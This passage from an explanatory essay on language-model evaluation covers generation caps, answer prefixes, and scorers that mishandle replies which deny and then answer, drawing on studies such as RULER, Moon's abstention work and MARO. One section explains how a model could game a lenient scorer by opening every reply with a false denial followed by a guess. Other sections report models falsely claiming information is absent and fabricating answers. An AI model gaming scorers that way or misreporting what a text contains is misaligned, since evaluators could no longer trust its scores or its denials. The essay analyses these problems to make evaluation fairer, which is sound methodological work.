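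The higher cap raised the score from 66.8 to 70.0 percent. The number of replies that reached the cap fell from 150 to 124 out of 500, and the number without any program fell from 35 to 21. Since only 35 replies had no program under the 128,000-token cap, at least 115 of the 150 that reached it had already produced one. Gao and colleagues explain that the model had often reached a solution and then kept rechecking it.

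Eight of the replies used all 250,000 tokens and contained no program. In one, the model repeated a single phrase 7,743 times. For these replies $T$ may be infinite, in which case no cap would have been high enough. Two other models in the study, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, never reached 128,000 tokens, so the cap did not cause their wrong answers.

A higher limit on reply length recovers the answer after a denial if the model would have gone on to quote the planted sentence. If the reply ends with the denial, as Claude 2.1's often did, the model stops well before the limit, so raising it doesn't change the score. Some models might also write a longer apology when given a higher limit.

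Guedes de Souza and Panisson report that a higher cap sometimes seemed to make answers worse. On 19.1 percent of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, LLaMA-3 8B answered correctly at one cap but not at some higher cap, even with cut-off replies excluded. They interpret this as overthinking, in which extra tokens lead a model away from the right answer.

That interpretation is hard to accept for these replies because the software picked the most probable token at each step. A reply that ended naturally under one cap should therefore be identical under any higher one, with no extra tokens for overthinking. Variation between runs is a more likely cause, since small numerical differences can change which token is most probable. Verma found that changing only the software component that computes attention altered the text of 39 to 55 percent of replies from the same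 model.

Longer replies can be worse, however, when training rather than a higher cap makes them longer. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained versions of the same models with different length penalties. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base with a length penalty scored 24.7 percent with replies of about 6,600 tokens, while a version without one scored 19.5 percent with replies averaging more than 12,000 tokens. Because the two versions were trained differently, the result gives no reason to lower the cap on either one.

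### Caps in long-context tests

Test designers usually set the cap to suit the expected answer, so needle tests, which have very short answers, tend to have low caps. In RULER, the needle is often a seven-digit number, only a few tokens long. For replies like the Dolores Park one, any cap below about 50 tokens would cut off the answer, and a cap between 20 and 30 would leave little except the denial.

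RULER sets a separate cap for each task, which makes sense because the expected answers vary in length. One task requires a single number, and another requires the ten most common words in a list. RULER's scorer searches the whole output for the expected items, as in the formula above, and gives credit for each one it finds. When a question has several answers, each has its own $T$, so a low cap can cut off the last answers while the first ones still earn credit.

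The answer prefix in RULER also makes a low cap less likely to cut off the answer. Hsieh and colleagues added the prefix to prevent refusals and explanations, both of which would delay the answer. The prefix is part of the input, so it does not count towards the cap. The model can start its reply with the first digit of the number, so a cap slightly longer than the answer is enough.

The cap and the prefix therefore depend on each other. If an evaluator removes the prefix, perhaps to see how a chat model begins its replies, but keeps the cap, the model may reach the cap while still saying it cannot find the information or repeating the question. Hsieh and colleagues ask for both settings in their instructions for adding a new task to RULER.

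One published version of *LongBench*, a collection of long-document tasks in English and Chinese, similarly stores a maximum number of new tokens and an answer prefix with each example. The tasks range from short questions about several documents to summaries of government reports, so a single limit would be either too low for the summaries or far higher than necessary for the questions.

Other test programs allow longer replies. EvalScope, a software package for evaluating language models, uses the Dolores Park sentence as the default needle in its version of Kamradt's test. An example configuration in its documentation sets the cap at 512 tokens, about ten times the length of the refusal-then-answer reply, so the quotation would fit even after a denial several sentences long. The needle test by Wang and colleagues counted keywords in the first 100 tokens, which left room for a short denial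 before the answer but not for a long apology.

EvalScope's prompt also includes an instruction to keep the reply "short and direct". This may lower $T$ by preventing a long introduction, but it could also encourage a model that has opened with a denial to stop there. $T$ would then be infinite, and raising the cap would not produce the answer.

For a reasoning model, even 512 tokens may be too few. Qwen3-8B reached that limit on most of the school mathematics problems in Nie and colleagues' tests. Finding one sentence may take less reasoning than solving a problem, but a model could easily write that much while reasoning about several passages or about whether an odd sentence belongs in the essays. Reasoning can also come from the prompt. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,500 tasks with texts of up to about 256,000 tokens, includes a version of each prompt that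 tells the model to think step by step before its final answer. The scorer uses the text after the marker "[Answer]", so a reply that reaches the cap before the marker has no answer to score.

Evaluators can run the same benchmark with different caps. NVIDIA, whose researchers created RULER, also distributes software that runs it. That software uses RULER's own caps unless the user sets a maximum number of new tokens. If two teams test the same model with different caps, and the model tends to open with a denial, the team with the lower cap could record failures on questions where the other team records correct answers.

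## How scorers read a reply that both refuses and answers

Two teams can also record different results from the same finished reply, because its denial and its answer point to different verdicts.

Verma measured how much a score can change when only the extractor changes, meaning the rule for picking the final answer out of a reply. He applied three extractors to one saved set of Qwen3-8B's replies to the 1,319 GSM8K problems. Taking the last number in the reply gave an accuracy of 90.37 percent. Taking the number after a "####" marker gave 87.87 percent, because some replies had their final value elsewhere. A looser rule, which looked first for wording such as "answer is" or for an equation at the end, gave 54.59 percent, because it sometimes picked a number from the middle of the calculation.

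The text was identical each time, so the extractor alone caused the 35.78-point spread. These replies contained worked solutions rather than denials, but the difficulty is similar. A reply with several numbers has several possible answers, and the extractor determines which one counts. In the Dolores Park reply, the choice is between a denial and a quotation.

### Five scorers on the same replies

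Suppose the expected answer is again "Dolores Park" and the scorer receives the whole reply. Three common scorers are exact match, a search for the expected answer anywhere in the reply, and a model judge.

Two other scoring rules check for phrases from a list of denials. A first-sentence rule records an abstention if the reply's first sentence contains one, and otherwise runs the search. A refusal-keyword rule does the same but checks the whole reply.

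The table shows how these scorers rate the Dolores Park reply and three other invented replies. The phrase list here contains "do not give", "cannot find" and "not sure". The last column shows what a competent judge would probably say.

| Reply | Exact match | Search | First-sentence rule | Refusal-keyword rule | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Dolores Park reply, with denial and quotation | Wrong | Correct | Abstained | Abstained | Correct |
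| "Visit the Golden Gate Bridge, not Dolores Park." | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| "San Francisco comes up several times. I cannot find any advice about what to do there." | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Abstained | Abstained |
| "Sit in Dolores Park with a sandwich. I'm not sure the author was serious." | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Abstained | Correct |

Different scorers give the Dolores Park reply all three possible verdicts. Exact match marks it wrong because it fails any full sentence, with or without a denial. Nearly all of this scorer's errors are right answers marked wrong. It can make the opposite error only when the reply is just "Dolores Park", which passes even if the model guessed.

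The search ignores the denial and everything else around the answer, so it passes the Golden Gate Bridge reply, which mentions Dolores Park only to reject it. It would also pass a reply that listed every park in the city. The first-sentence and refusal-keyword rules make the same mistake when they find no denial, because they then fall back on the search.

The first-sentence rule scores the third reply as a wrong answer, because the model mentions San Francisco before saying that it found nothing. The refusal-keyword rule correctly scores that reply as an abstention, but it also scores the fourth reply as one, although the fourth reply's answer is right and its doubt is about the author's tone.

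Both rules also depend on their phrase lists. Moon used a first-sentence rule with ten phrases, including "I don't know", "not sure", "cannot answer" and "unknown". None of them occurs in "the essays do not give a definite answer", so the rule would count the Dolores Park reply as an attempt and mark it correct because it contains the expected answer. If the model had opened with "I don't know what the essays recommend", the rule would have recorded an abstention. It would also record an abstention if the first sentence correctly named the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier, because the name contains "unknown".

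### A first-sentence rule against a judge

Moon compared this rule with a model judge on a large set of real replies. Moon tested whether open models abstain when prompted to do so if their chance of being right is below a stated level, such as 75 percent. The models answered 1,000 short factual questions. The judge, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and Moon counted "not attempted" as an abstention.

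To check both scorers, Moon labelled a sample of replies without knowing which model had written them or how they had been graded. A separate copy of Claude labelled the same replies, and Moon then decided the final label where their labels differed. On 240 replies drawn at random, the judge agreed with the final labels 97.1 percent of the time and the first-sentence rule agreed 83.8 percent of the time. Moon also picked 60 replies on which the two scorers disagreed. The judge matched the final labels on 86.7 percent of these, and the rule matched them on 10.0 percent.

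The choice of scorer had a large effect on one model, the released version of OLMo 3 7B. At the 75 percent threshold, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 3 and an abstention earned 0. The model's average was −0.234 with the judge and −0.543 with a score that used the first-sentence rule, a gap of 0.309. Moon attributes 0.273 of this gap to how abstentions were coded. The remaining 0.036 arises because the second score graded the answers the model gave when told never to abstain, not the answers in the original replies.

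An appendix shows how the two scorers coded the 1,000 replies.

| | Rule: answered | Rule: abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: answered | 234 | 64 |
| Judge: abstained | 143 | 559 |

The 64 replies that opened with an abstention phrase but contained an attempt to answer are the most likely to be refusal-then-answer replies. Some may be hedges, since "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1847" would be counted among them. Others may be neither, because the rule matches words without regard to their meaning. The count also leaves out denials whose wording is not on the list.

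Moon's tables imply that OLMo 3 gave 6 such replies in 1,000 after the first stage of its chat training, 118 after the second, which used preference data, and 64 in the released version. None of the nine tested versions of three other models gave more than 2 in 1,000. The second stage may have taught OLMo 3 to express doubt before answering, but comparing training stages cannot show which part of the training was responsible.

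The gap between the two scores came from the 143 replies that the judge coded as abstentions and the rule coded as answers, not from these 64. When told never to abstain, the model was right on 18 percent of those 143 questions, or about 26 of them. The rule therefore added about 26 points for right answers and subtracted 351 for 117 wrong ones, while the judge's coding gave zero. Over 1,000 questions, that is a difference of 0.325.

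The 64 replies reduced this difference. The judge's coding treated them as answers, and the published totals imply that about 35 were right and 29 wrong, for a net loss of 52 points. The rule's coding gave them zero. The two effects together give

$$0.325-0.052=0.273.$$

Most of the discrepancy therefore came from abstentions that the model declared after its first sentence or not at all. About a quarter of the 143 replies had reached the generation cap, so some may have been neither abstentions nor answers. Moon found undeclared abstentions in the other models too. For those models, the rule recorded almost no abstentions, while the judge recorded between 3 and 13 percent.

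The two scorers disagreed about whether a reply was an abstention in 9.3 percent of cases. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to the prompt reduced this to 0.4 percent, but it also raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. The replies became easy to score because the models had almost stopped answering, so the results no longer described their behaviour under the original prompt.

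### Unfinished replies recorded as abstentions

For reasoning models, Moon also counted some replies that contained neither a denial nor an answer as abstentions. The judge graded only the text after the working text. If the model reached the generation cap before finishing its working text, Moon recorded an abstention.

OLMo 3 Think, a reasoning version of the same model, was given 100 questions with a cap of 4,096 tokens. At the 75 percent threshold, 35 replies were recorded as abstentions, but 17 of them were unfinished. With no scoring rule in the prompt, 18 of the 21 recorded abstentions were unfinished. The recorded rates therefore greatly overstate how often the model declined to answer.

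Counting unfinished replies as wrong would introduce a different error. It would treat 17 replies that gave no answer as wrong answers, lowering the model's average score at the 75 percent threshold from −0.43 to −0.94. A separate label for unfinished replies would avoid both errors.

Another reasoning model in the study never marked the end of its working text, so the judge graded everything it wrote. The judge recorded abstentions in 20 percent of the model's replies, while the first-sentence rule flagged 1 percent. Moon did not resolve this difference, which could arise if the judge treated doubts in the working text as part of the final reply, or if the rule missed abstentions that came after the first sentence.

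### Coding by keywords and length

*MARO*, the study of Korean policy documents, gives each reply one of three labels. A "clean refusal" declines to answer and supplies nothing instead. A "hedge" admits that evidence is missing but still gives related or insufficient information. An "answer" attempts to answer without admitting that evidence is missing.

A script labeled the replies by keywords and length. It coded a reply as a clean refusal if the reply contained the Korean phrase for "cannot be confirmed" and was shorter than 400 characters. It coded longer replies with that phrase as hedges, along with replies that contained one of seven other phrases, such as "not stated". It coded all other replies as answers. Length is a rough sign of content, because a long reply probably contains more than a refusal.

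This method can label a short refusal-then-answer reply differently depending on which synonym the denial uses. The Dolores Park reply, for example, has about 240 characters. If its denial used the English equivalent of "cannot be confirmed", the script would code it as a clean refusal despite the quotation. If the denial used "not stated", the script would code it as a hedge. Korean text is more compact than English, so the 400-character limit does not transfer exactly, but the problem could arise in either language.

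The reply doesn't fit any of the definitions well either. It supplies the answer, so it is not a clean refusal. The answer is exactly what the user asked for, so it is not a hedge in this study's sense. It also contains a denial, which rules out the third label. The study cites a survey of abstention by Wen and colleagues that uses a more fitting term, "partial abstention", for a reply that declines and then answers. XSTEST's term "partial refusal" is similar but broader.

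The labels still showed a difference that a yes-or-no measure would have missed. The study compared a five-stage system, which plans, searches, drafts, writes and checks, to a simpler one that searches once and answers. Each system answered 100 questions three times, and the table shows the range of counts across those runs.

| System | Questions | Clean refusals | Hedges | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
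| Five-stage | 10 unanswerable | 0 | 7–9 | 1–3 |
| Simple | 10 unanswerable | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Five-stage | 90 answerable | 0 | 0–1 | 89–90 |
| Simple | 90 answerable | 18–19 | 0 | 71–72 |

The five-stage system usually responds to an unanswerable question with a hedge: it states that the information is missing, then gives something else instead. If hedges are scored as abstentions, the system appears to recognise most unanswerable questions, but if they are scored as answers, it appears to answer nearly all of them without detecting the problem. Giving hedges a third label, separate from abstentions and answers, makes the usual behaviour visible in the results.

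However, the count of zero hedges for the simple system is doubtful. In a separate error analysis, the researchers describe two of its incomplete answers to answerable questions as partial refusals. The script must have coded these replies as clean refusals or as plain answers, the two mistakes it would be likely to make with a short refusal-then-answer reply.

Human reviewers gave 80 verdicts on whether replies to the unanswerable questions had refused. A model judge's yes-or-no verdict matched 45 (56 percent), and the script's clean-refusal label matched 67 (84 percent). But the script only had to tell two consistent styles apart, because every reply from the simple system was a clean refusal and none from the five-stage system was. No human checked the boundary between hedges and answers, where a refusal-then-answer reply would be hardest to classify.

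The judge may have done poorly partly because it was asked whether a reply had declined instead of supplying figures for a nearby year or region. A hedge declines and also supplies those figures, so neither "yes" nor "no" describes it well. One of the human reviewers also misunderstood the question, at first thinking it asked whether the system should have refused, and had to rate ten pairs of replies again.

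One question in the study asked for the city of Cheongju's 2024 budget for an on-demand bus service. The five-stage system replied that the material did not state the figure, then wrote "However" and gave general bus subsidies from 2019 and 2020. This reply has the same structure as the Dolores Park reply, but here the denial was true and the information after it did not answer the question. A rule based only on denial phrases and length cannot tell the two replies apart, so the scorer also has to check whether the information after the denial is what the user asked for.

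### What judges are told to do

A model judge can make that check, but its verdict depends on its instructions, and two widely used sets treat doubt in opposite ways.

SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, and Moon's judge used a version of its grading template. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) includes a judging prompt with the same three grades and wording that matches the template. One of the prompt's examples asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. The reply "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" counts as correct despite the doubt, because it contains all the important information in the expected answer and nothing that contradicts it.

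*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, which include many questions that a model should not answer definitively. It defines abstention much more broadly, as refraining from answering directly, such as by expressing uncertainty, adding caveats or answering only part of the question. The reply about the Obama children expresses uncertainty, so it could count as an abstention here.

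The two sets of instructions also lead to different problems with the Dolores Park reply. Under the SimpleQA conditions, the judge must decide whether the denial contradicts the expected answer. Read literally, it does not, because "the essays do not give a definite answer" is a claim about the essays and "Dolores Park" is a place in San Francisco, so the reply should be graded correct. But if the judge takes the expected answer to mean "the essays recommend Dolores Park", the denial does contradict it. The template was written for questions without a source text, so it does not need to specify which reading to use.

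Under AbstentionBench's definition, the opening expresses a lack of information, but the reply as a whole still answers the question. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, is asked whether the reply is an abstention and can only output "yes" or "no". If it outputs "no", a second prompt checks whether the answer is correct, and the quotation can earn credit. If it outputs "yes", the evaluation records an abstention on an answerable question and does not check the quotation.

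That mistake would barely affect the benchmark's main result. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Recall excludes answerable questions, so a model could open many correct answers with a denial and keep the same recall. False abstentions lower precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Kirichenko and colleagues found precision to be generally high and gave it less attention.

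The broad definition can give too much credit on unanswerable questions. The Cheongju reply says the figure is missing and then offers others. Because the definition allows an abstention to include caveats and partial answers, a judge could count this reply as a success, even though a reader might use the wrong subsidy figure. *MARO* warns that this kind of hedge can mislead as much as a confident wrong answer.

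A judge's overall accuracy is a poor measure of how it handles these replies. Kirichenko and colleagues' judge was right on 88 percent of a sample that people had labelled. If 2 percent of the replies in a test both deny and answer, a judge could get every one wrong and lose only 2 percentage points of accuracy. To find out how a judge scores these replies, an evaluator would have to collect enough of them and label them separately, much as Moon did with the 60 disputed ones.

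The material around a reply can also change its grade. *MARO* gave its judge the same 100 replies twice, with and without the record of the system's final checking stage. Five correctness grades changed, and all five were higher with the record. One of them, for an unanswerable question, rose from 0 to 2, the full range of the scale. A judge that would otherwise penalise a denial might similarly overlook it if given a record showing that the system had found the right passage.

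### Does the reply deserve credit?

The argument for giving credit is that the user asked what the essays recommend and got the answer, in a quotation the scorer can check. A zero would treat the Dolores Park reply the same as one that recommends the Golden Gate Bridge. If the test is meant to measure whether a model can find a sentence in a long text, that is a serious error, because the quotation shows that the model found it.

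However, the reply begins with a false statement about the document. A hurried user may stop reading there, and software that looks for refusals at the start of a reply may discard the rest. A user who reads to the end has to choose between two incompatible claims and can't tell which to trust without checking the source. The second half is right in the Dolores Park reply, but the first half is right in the Cheongju reply.

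Lenient scoring would also reward a bad strategy. Suppose a scorer gives credit on answerable questions if the correct answer appears anywhere in the reply, and on unanswerable questions if a denial appears anywhere. A model could then start every reply with "The text does not say" and add its best guess. It would get full marks on the unanswerable questions and lose nothing on the others, even though its denials would carry no information.

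The same problem arises when wrong answers carry a penalty. Let $p$ be the chance that the model's answer is right. Under Moon's scoring at the 75 percent threshold, a direct answer earns on average

$$p-3(1-p)=4p-3,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.75. If the scorer counts a denial followed by a right answer as correct, but a denial followed by a wrong answer as an abstention, the average is simply $p$. A model that is right half the time would lose an average of 1 point per question by answering directly and gain 0.5 by putting a denial first.

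A fair scorer therefore has to classify the reply the same way whether the answer is right or wrong. About 35 of Moon's 64 replies were right and 29 were wrong, so together they score about −52 points if they all count as answers and 0 if they all count as abstentions. If only the right ones counted as answers, they would score about +35. Treating a denial followed by an answer as an answer can lower the model's score, because wrong answers are penalized too.

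When testing retrieval, it is best to score the answer and record the denial as a separate fault. For a product whose users may read only the first line, the denial matters more, and a failing grade can be reasonable. In either case, a scorer can record separately whether the reply denies having the answer and whether it answers correctly.

In the invented grid of 225 needle prompts, searching each reply for the right answer would give a score of 100 percent, while checking the first sentence against a suitable list of refusal phrases would give 80 percent. If the evaluator labeled correct answers and false denials separately, they could report that all 225 replies contained the right answer and that 45 of them also falsely stated that it could not be found.

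## Telling inability from reluctance in a test result

A reader who sees only the 80 percent may conclude that the model could not find the needle in 45 of the texts. The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model scored low on the test.
2. Every question asks for something that is in the text.
3. Therefore, the model cannot retrieve that information.

The argument also assumes that a model able to retrieve an answer will give it in a form that earns credit, so the conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. That assumption fails if the model denies having the answer and stops, if the generation cap cuts off the reply, or if the scorer marks it incorrectly. Claude 2.1 is an example of the first failure, since its score rose from 27 to 98 percent with an answer prefix.

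An evaluator can test for these failures one at a time, starting with checks that need only the saved replies. In an invented example, a chat model answers 225 needle prompts and the scorer marks 90 replies correct, for an accuracy of 40 percent.

### From the stopping reason to the final answer

The evaluator first checks why each reply ended and what share of replies were cut off at the length cap. Verma calls this share, the truncation rate, the primary diagnostic. If many replies were cut off, the score does not yet measure ability. If almost none were, the cause is in the model, the prompt, the scorer or the testing software. In this test, 60 of the 135 failed replies reached the cap.

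The next step is to raise the cap on a calibration sample, a set of questions kept apart from the main test, until the score levels off. Verma advises stopping when truncation is near zero and the score is within a preset distance of its plateau. The resulting cap suits only one combination of model, task, prompt format and reasoning mode. Verma also recommends publishing every score with the cap, the distribution of reply lengths, the share of replies that reached the cap, and the stopping conditions. When the evaluator in the example reruns the test with a higher cap, 35 of the 60 cut-off replies give the right answer and 25 end with a denial.

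That leaves 100 failures. The evaluator reads them all (in a larger test, a random sample would be enough) and labels each reply's opening and final answer separately. Fifteen replies open with a denial and then give the right answer, so the scorer wrongly counted them as failures. Another 70 contain only a denial, and the remaining 15 give a wrong answer.

A reply's opening is usually a good guide to the rest. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models on questions with and without answers. Just before the first token, they compared the most likely token that would begin an abstention with the most likely other token. The stronger of the two predicted whether the full reply would abstain or answer in 97.6 percent of cases. Refusal-then-answer replies may be among the exceptions, depending on how the researchers labelled them. But replies that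 are rare overall can make up a large share of the failures, so the second label is worth the effort.

Finally, the evaluator reruns the test with the answer prefix "The best thing to do in San Francisco, according to the essays, is". Of the 70 questions where the model had only said it could not find the information, it now gets 60 right and 10 wrong. The other results stay the same. The evaluator has to compare the two results for each question to know this, because a prefix can also turn right answers into wrong ones, which the totals alone would not show.

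| What the checks found | Replies |
|---|---|
| Right answer, scored as right | 90 |
| Right answer beyond the original cap | 35 |
| Right answer rejected by the scorer | 15 |
| Denial only, but right answer with a prefix | 60 |
| No right answer in any run | 25 |

Only the last row is consistent with the model being unable to retrieve the sentence. It contains 25 prompts, or 11 percent of the total, although the model originally failed on 60 percent. Even those 25 failures may not show inability, since another prompt might have produced the right answer.

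### Types of failure in long texts

An evaluator can also sort the failed replies into finer categories. In *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models*, Leng, Havens and colleagues (2024) gave 20 models questions with retrieved documents, in prompts of 2,000 to 128,000 tokens and, for some models, up to 2 million. They read samples of the failures and defined categories, then had GPT-4o sort the failures of selected models. The table merges two of their categories and leaves out "others". The last column is an interpretation added here, not a finding from their study.

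| Type | Example | Does it suggest failed retrieval? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | GPT-4 names the wrong singers for a song in a film | Yes, though the model may have answered from memory |
| Refusal | Claude 3 Sonnet declines because of copyright | Not if the reason is copyright |
| Instruction not followed | DBRX summarises a table of goalscorers instead of naming the top one | Only weakly |
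| Repeated or random text | Mixtral repeats one Chinese character | Unclear, since the whole reply broke down |
| Empty reply | No text | No |
| Blocked prompt | Gemini's safety filter stops the request | No, because the model never replied |

Asked who played Mrs Warboys in the sitcom *One Foot in the Grave*, Claude 3 Sonnet replied that it could not reproduce copyrighted material. Its average score over three sets of questions fell from 0.668 with 16,000 tokens to 0.485 with 125,000. On one of the sets, Natural Questions, most of its failures were copyright refusals, and the retrieval system had supplied relevant material for every question once prompts reached 8,000 tokens. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the model had trouble finding information in a long prompt.

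Leng and colleagues' refusal category is too broad for studying denials. It also includes replies stating that the context lacked the answer or was irrelevant, and such a statement, when false, can result from a failed search. They sorted only replies that their judge had marked wrong, so their counts omit any refusal-then-answer reply that the judge accepted.

Hsieh and colleagues found different failures when they tested one model, Yi-34B, under conditions designed to prevent refusals. In texts of more than 128,000 tokens, it sometimes returned only part of a 32-digit identifier. When similar needles filled the text, it often returned a value located near the right one in the text. When the task was to list the most common words, over 80 percent of its output at 128,000 tokens was a string copied from the worked example in the prompt. A partial identifier or a neighbouring value is better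 evidence of weak retrieval than a low score, because it shows that the model answered and came close.

### RULER's answer prefix

These results come from RULER, a benchmark that makes the answer prefix part of every task. Its basic needle task asks for the "magic number" that the text gives for a word, such as "long-context". For most models, the software starts the assistant's turn with "The special magic number for long-context mentioned in the provided text is". The model continues the sentence, and the scorer checks whether the number appears in the continuation. Hsieh and colleagues ran 500 examples of each task at each of six text lengths.

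The prefix discourages refusals and explanations. It also repeats the question's words directly before the answer, where they may help retrieval heads, and includes the claim that the text mentions a number. A high score therefore shows that the model can retrieve the number under very favourable conditions.

The conditions also differed between models. GPT-4's template has no marker for the assistant's turn. The prefix comes after the question and a request to answer directly without explanation, apparently all in the user's message, so GPT-4 could still have begun its reply with a denial. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they did only preliminary tests of the effect of prompt wording.

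Later versions of the test make the prefix optional. NVIDIA's *Long-context*, a guide to the company's evaluation software, lists three modes for RULER. The "default" mode, for models that do not reason first, uses the prefix, as does the "base" mode. The "chat" mode, for chat models with or without reasoning, omits it. A second NVIDIA package has separate chat and completions versions of the test for each text length.

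The prefix-free mode exists partly because testers can't always write the start of a model's reply. They need a text-completion interface, which continues any raw text it receives. A chat interface normally takes complete messages and starts a new reply. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of models that keep reasoning after being told not to, left GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash out of its prefix experiment because the researchers could not verify that those models' interfaces would continue an unfinished reply.

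The other reason is that a prefix at the start of the reply prompts a reasoning model to answer before it has reasoned. *LoongRL* (2025), which describes a method for training models to reason over long texts, used RULER's prefix for ordinary models but removed it for reasoning models, because these tended to reason first instead of completing the sentence. The reasoning models could write up to 8,192 tokens, which gave them room to reason, and the scorer looked for the answer after a marker. Only the ordinary models had the prefix to protect against opening denials, so these differences in procedure could partly explain any difference in scores between the two groups.

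### What a prefix changes

The main objection to a prefix is that it changes the task. People who use a chat assistant do not write the beginning of its answer, so a score obtained with a prefix measures how the model performs in a situation they never encounter.

A prefix can also raise a score by making replies fit the scoring method. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions, scored only by the probabilities of the answer options as the next token. A fixed opening phrase raised accuracy by 6.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 7.3 points for Phi-4 14B. The phrase was the same for every question, so it could not have revealed the answers. It probably made the model more likely to name an option in the one token that was scored.

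Prefixes also cause failures. The prefix in *Thinking Inertia* began "The answer is" and opened a box for the model to fill in. The models left 877 boxes empty and 532 unclosed, and the scorer could not read an answer in another 447. The scorer graded only the first box, so a model got no credit for correcting itself afterwards.

A more serious risk is that the prefix leads the model to invent an answer when the text contains none. After "The best thing to do in San Francisco, according to the essays, is", a model can still write "not stated", but an invented tip is a more natural continuation. RULER's needle tasks cannot detect this problem, because the text always contains the needle.

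To find out, the evaluator in the example adds 225 texts without the Dolores Park sentence. Each contains a similar sentence about another city, so the model cannot pass just by noticing whether something looks out of place. Kim and colleagues use the same idea in one of their tasks, where the text gives four magic numbers, none of them for the word in the question, and the right answer is "none". With the higher cap and the scorer's errors corrected, the results are:

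| | No prefix | Prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Answer present (225 texts) | 140 right, 70 denials, 15 wrong | 200 right, 25 wrong |
| Answer absent (225 texts) | 215 denials, 10 fabrications | 90 denials, 135 fabrications |

The prefix adds 60 right answers and 125 fabrications. A test that used only the first row would show a gain of 27 percentage points. Across both rows, appropriate replies (right answers, plus denials when the answer is absent) fall from 355 to 290 out of 450.

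How far a user can trust an answer also depends on how often the text contains one. Let $\pi$ be the share of questions that the text answers. On those questions, let $c$ and $w$ be the rates of right and wrong answers, and let $f$ be the rate of fabrication on the rest. The chance that an answer is right, given that the model gives one, is

$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi(c+w)+(1-\pi)f}.$$

If the text contains answers to half of the questions, this is 85 percent without the prefix and 56 percent with it. The prefix does much less harm if the text contains answers to nine out of ten, where the figures are 90 and 83 percent.

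In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) measured a similar effect using forms instead of prefixes. One task asked about a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed. When GPT-5.5 answered in prose, it never invented anything about the customer. When the form required it to enter the customer's mood, it invented one in all 20 trials, usually inferring frustration from details such as a high priority level. In the field for a quotation, which accepted free text, it wrote that none was available.

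When the transcript was present, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models in the study filled in every required field correctly. A test that used only transcribed calls would therefore have revealed no problem with the form. Formats do not affect all models alike. The Claude models invented nothing about the customer in any format, but one of them, Sonnet 4.6, described the replies to a social media post in 98 percent of trials without having seen any, even when it answered in prose.

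A prefix in effect lowers the evidence a model needs before it answers. It does not help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but other methods may. Nguyen and colleagues found that their models' first-token preference favoured answering on 27 percent of unanswerable questions. They then trained a small classifier on the activity of the components that most affect this preference. The classifier chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the preference did, and it cut false abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The models' internal activity evidently contained useful information about whether to answer that their first token did not reflect.

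### Three claims about a score

The two-by-two table supports separate claims about what the model can retrieve, what it says by default, and what a user can rely on.

The 200 right answers with a prefix support the claim that the model can usually find this sentence in texts of these lengths. A success is stronger evidence of ability than a failure is of inability, provided the evaluator has ruled out guessing and memory.

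The run without a prefix measures what the model says by default. In that run, it answered 62 percent of the answerable questions correctly. This figure reflects both the model and its prompt. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt telling models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the models abstained more often when they should, and still responded to nearly as many of the questions they should answer.

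A user needs to know how often the model's answers are correct and how often its denials are. Without the prefix, 215 of the 285 denials in the example are correct, or 75 percent, so a user who receives one would have good reason to search the text as well.

These measures can move in opposite directions. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a training method that rewards a model for avoiding false statements. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B in one setting that allowed abstention and another that required an answer. Before the training, the model rarely abstained, and 22.3 percent of its answers to factual questions from PoPQA were right. Afterwards, it abstained on 55.2 percent of the questions and got 40.2 percent of the rest right. It therefore answered slightly fewer questions correctly overall, about 18 percent, but each answer it gave was much more likely to be right.

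### Comparing base and instruction-tuned models

Comparisons of base models with their instruction-tuned versions often mix claims about inability with claims about reluctance. In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) gave both kinds of model questions and retrieved documents, and told them to extract the answer or reply "NO-RES" if the documents did not contain it. The base models did 20 percent better on average.

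The settings favoured short, direct replies. On one question set, Natural Questions, replies were capped at 15 tokens and counted as correct if they contained the expected answer anywhere. An opening such as "Based on the provided documents, the answer is" uses more than half of those tokens, and a typical opening denial would use them all. A second version of the task asked for evidence as well as the answer, included a worked example and raised the cap to 200 tokens. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama 2 7B answered correctly with five documents in the prompt.

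| Version of Llama 2 7B | Answer only, 15-token cap | Answer with evidence, 200-token cap |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 30.22 | 34.09 |
| Chat, without its chat template | 19.21 | 32.16 |
| Chat, with its chat template | 0.45 | 8.45 |

Without its template, the chat model went from 11 points behind the base model to 2 points behind. The higher cap may explain much of this, but the request for evidence and the worked example changed at the same time. The chat model still did badly with the template, so the cap cannot be the only problem. Cuconasu and colleagues attribute the poor results with templates to wordy replies.

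The scoring also favored base models for ignoring an instruction. Models were told to reply "NO-RES" if the documents lacked the answer, but that reply received no credit, while a right answer from memory counted as correct. When given one document that lacked the answer, the chat version of Llama 2 wrote "NO-RES" 30.23 percent of the time, and the base version seldom did. Removing the instruction improved the tuned models' scores only slightly, and the base models still scored higher, so the instruction explains at most a small part of the gap.

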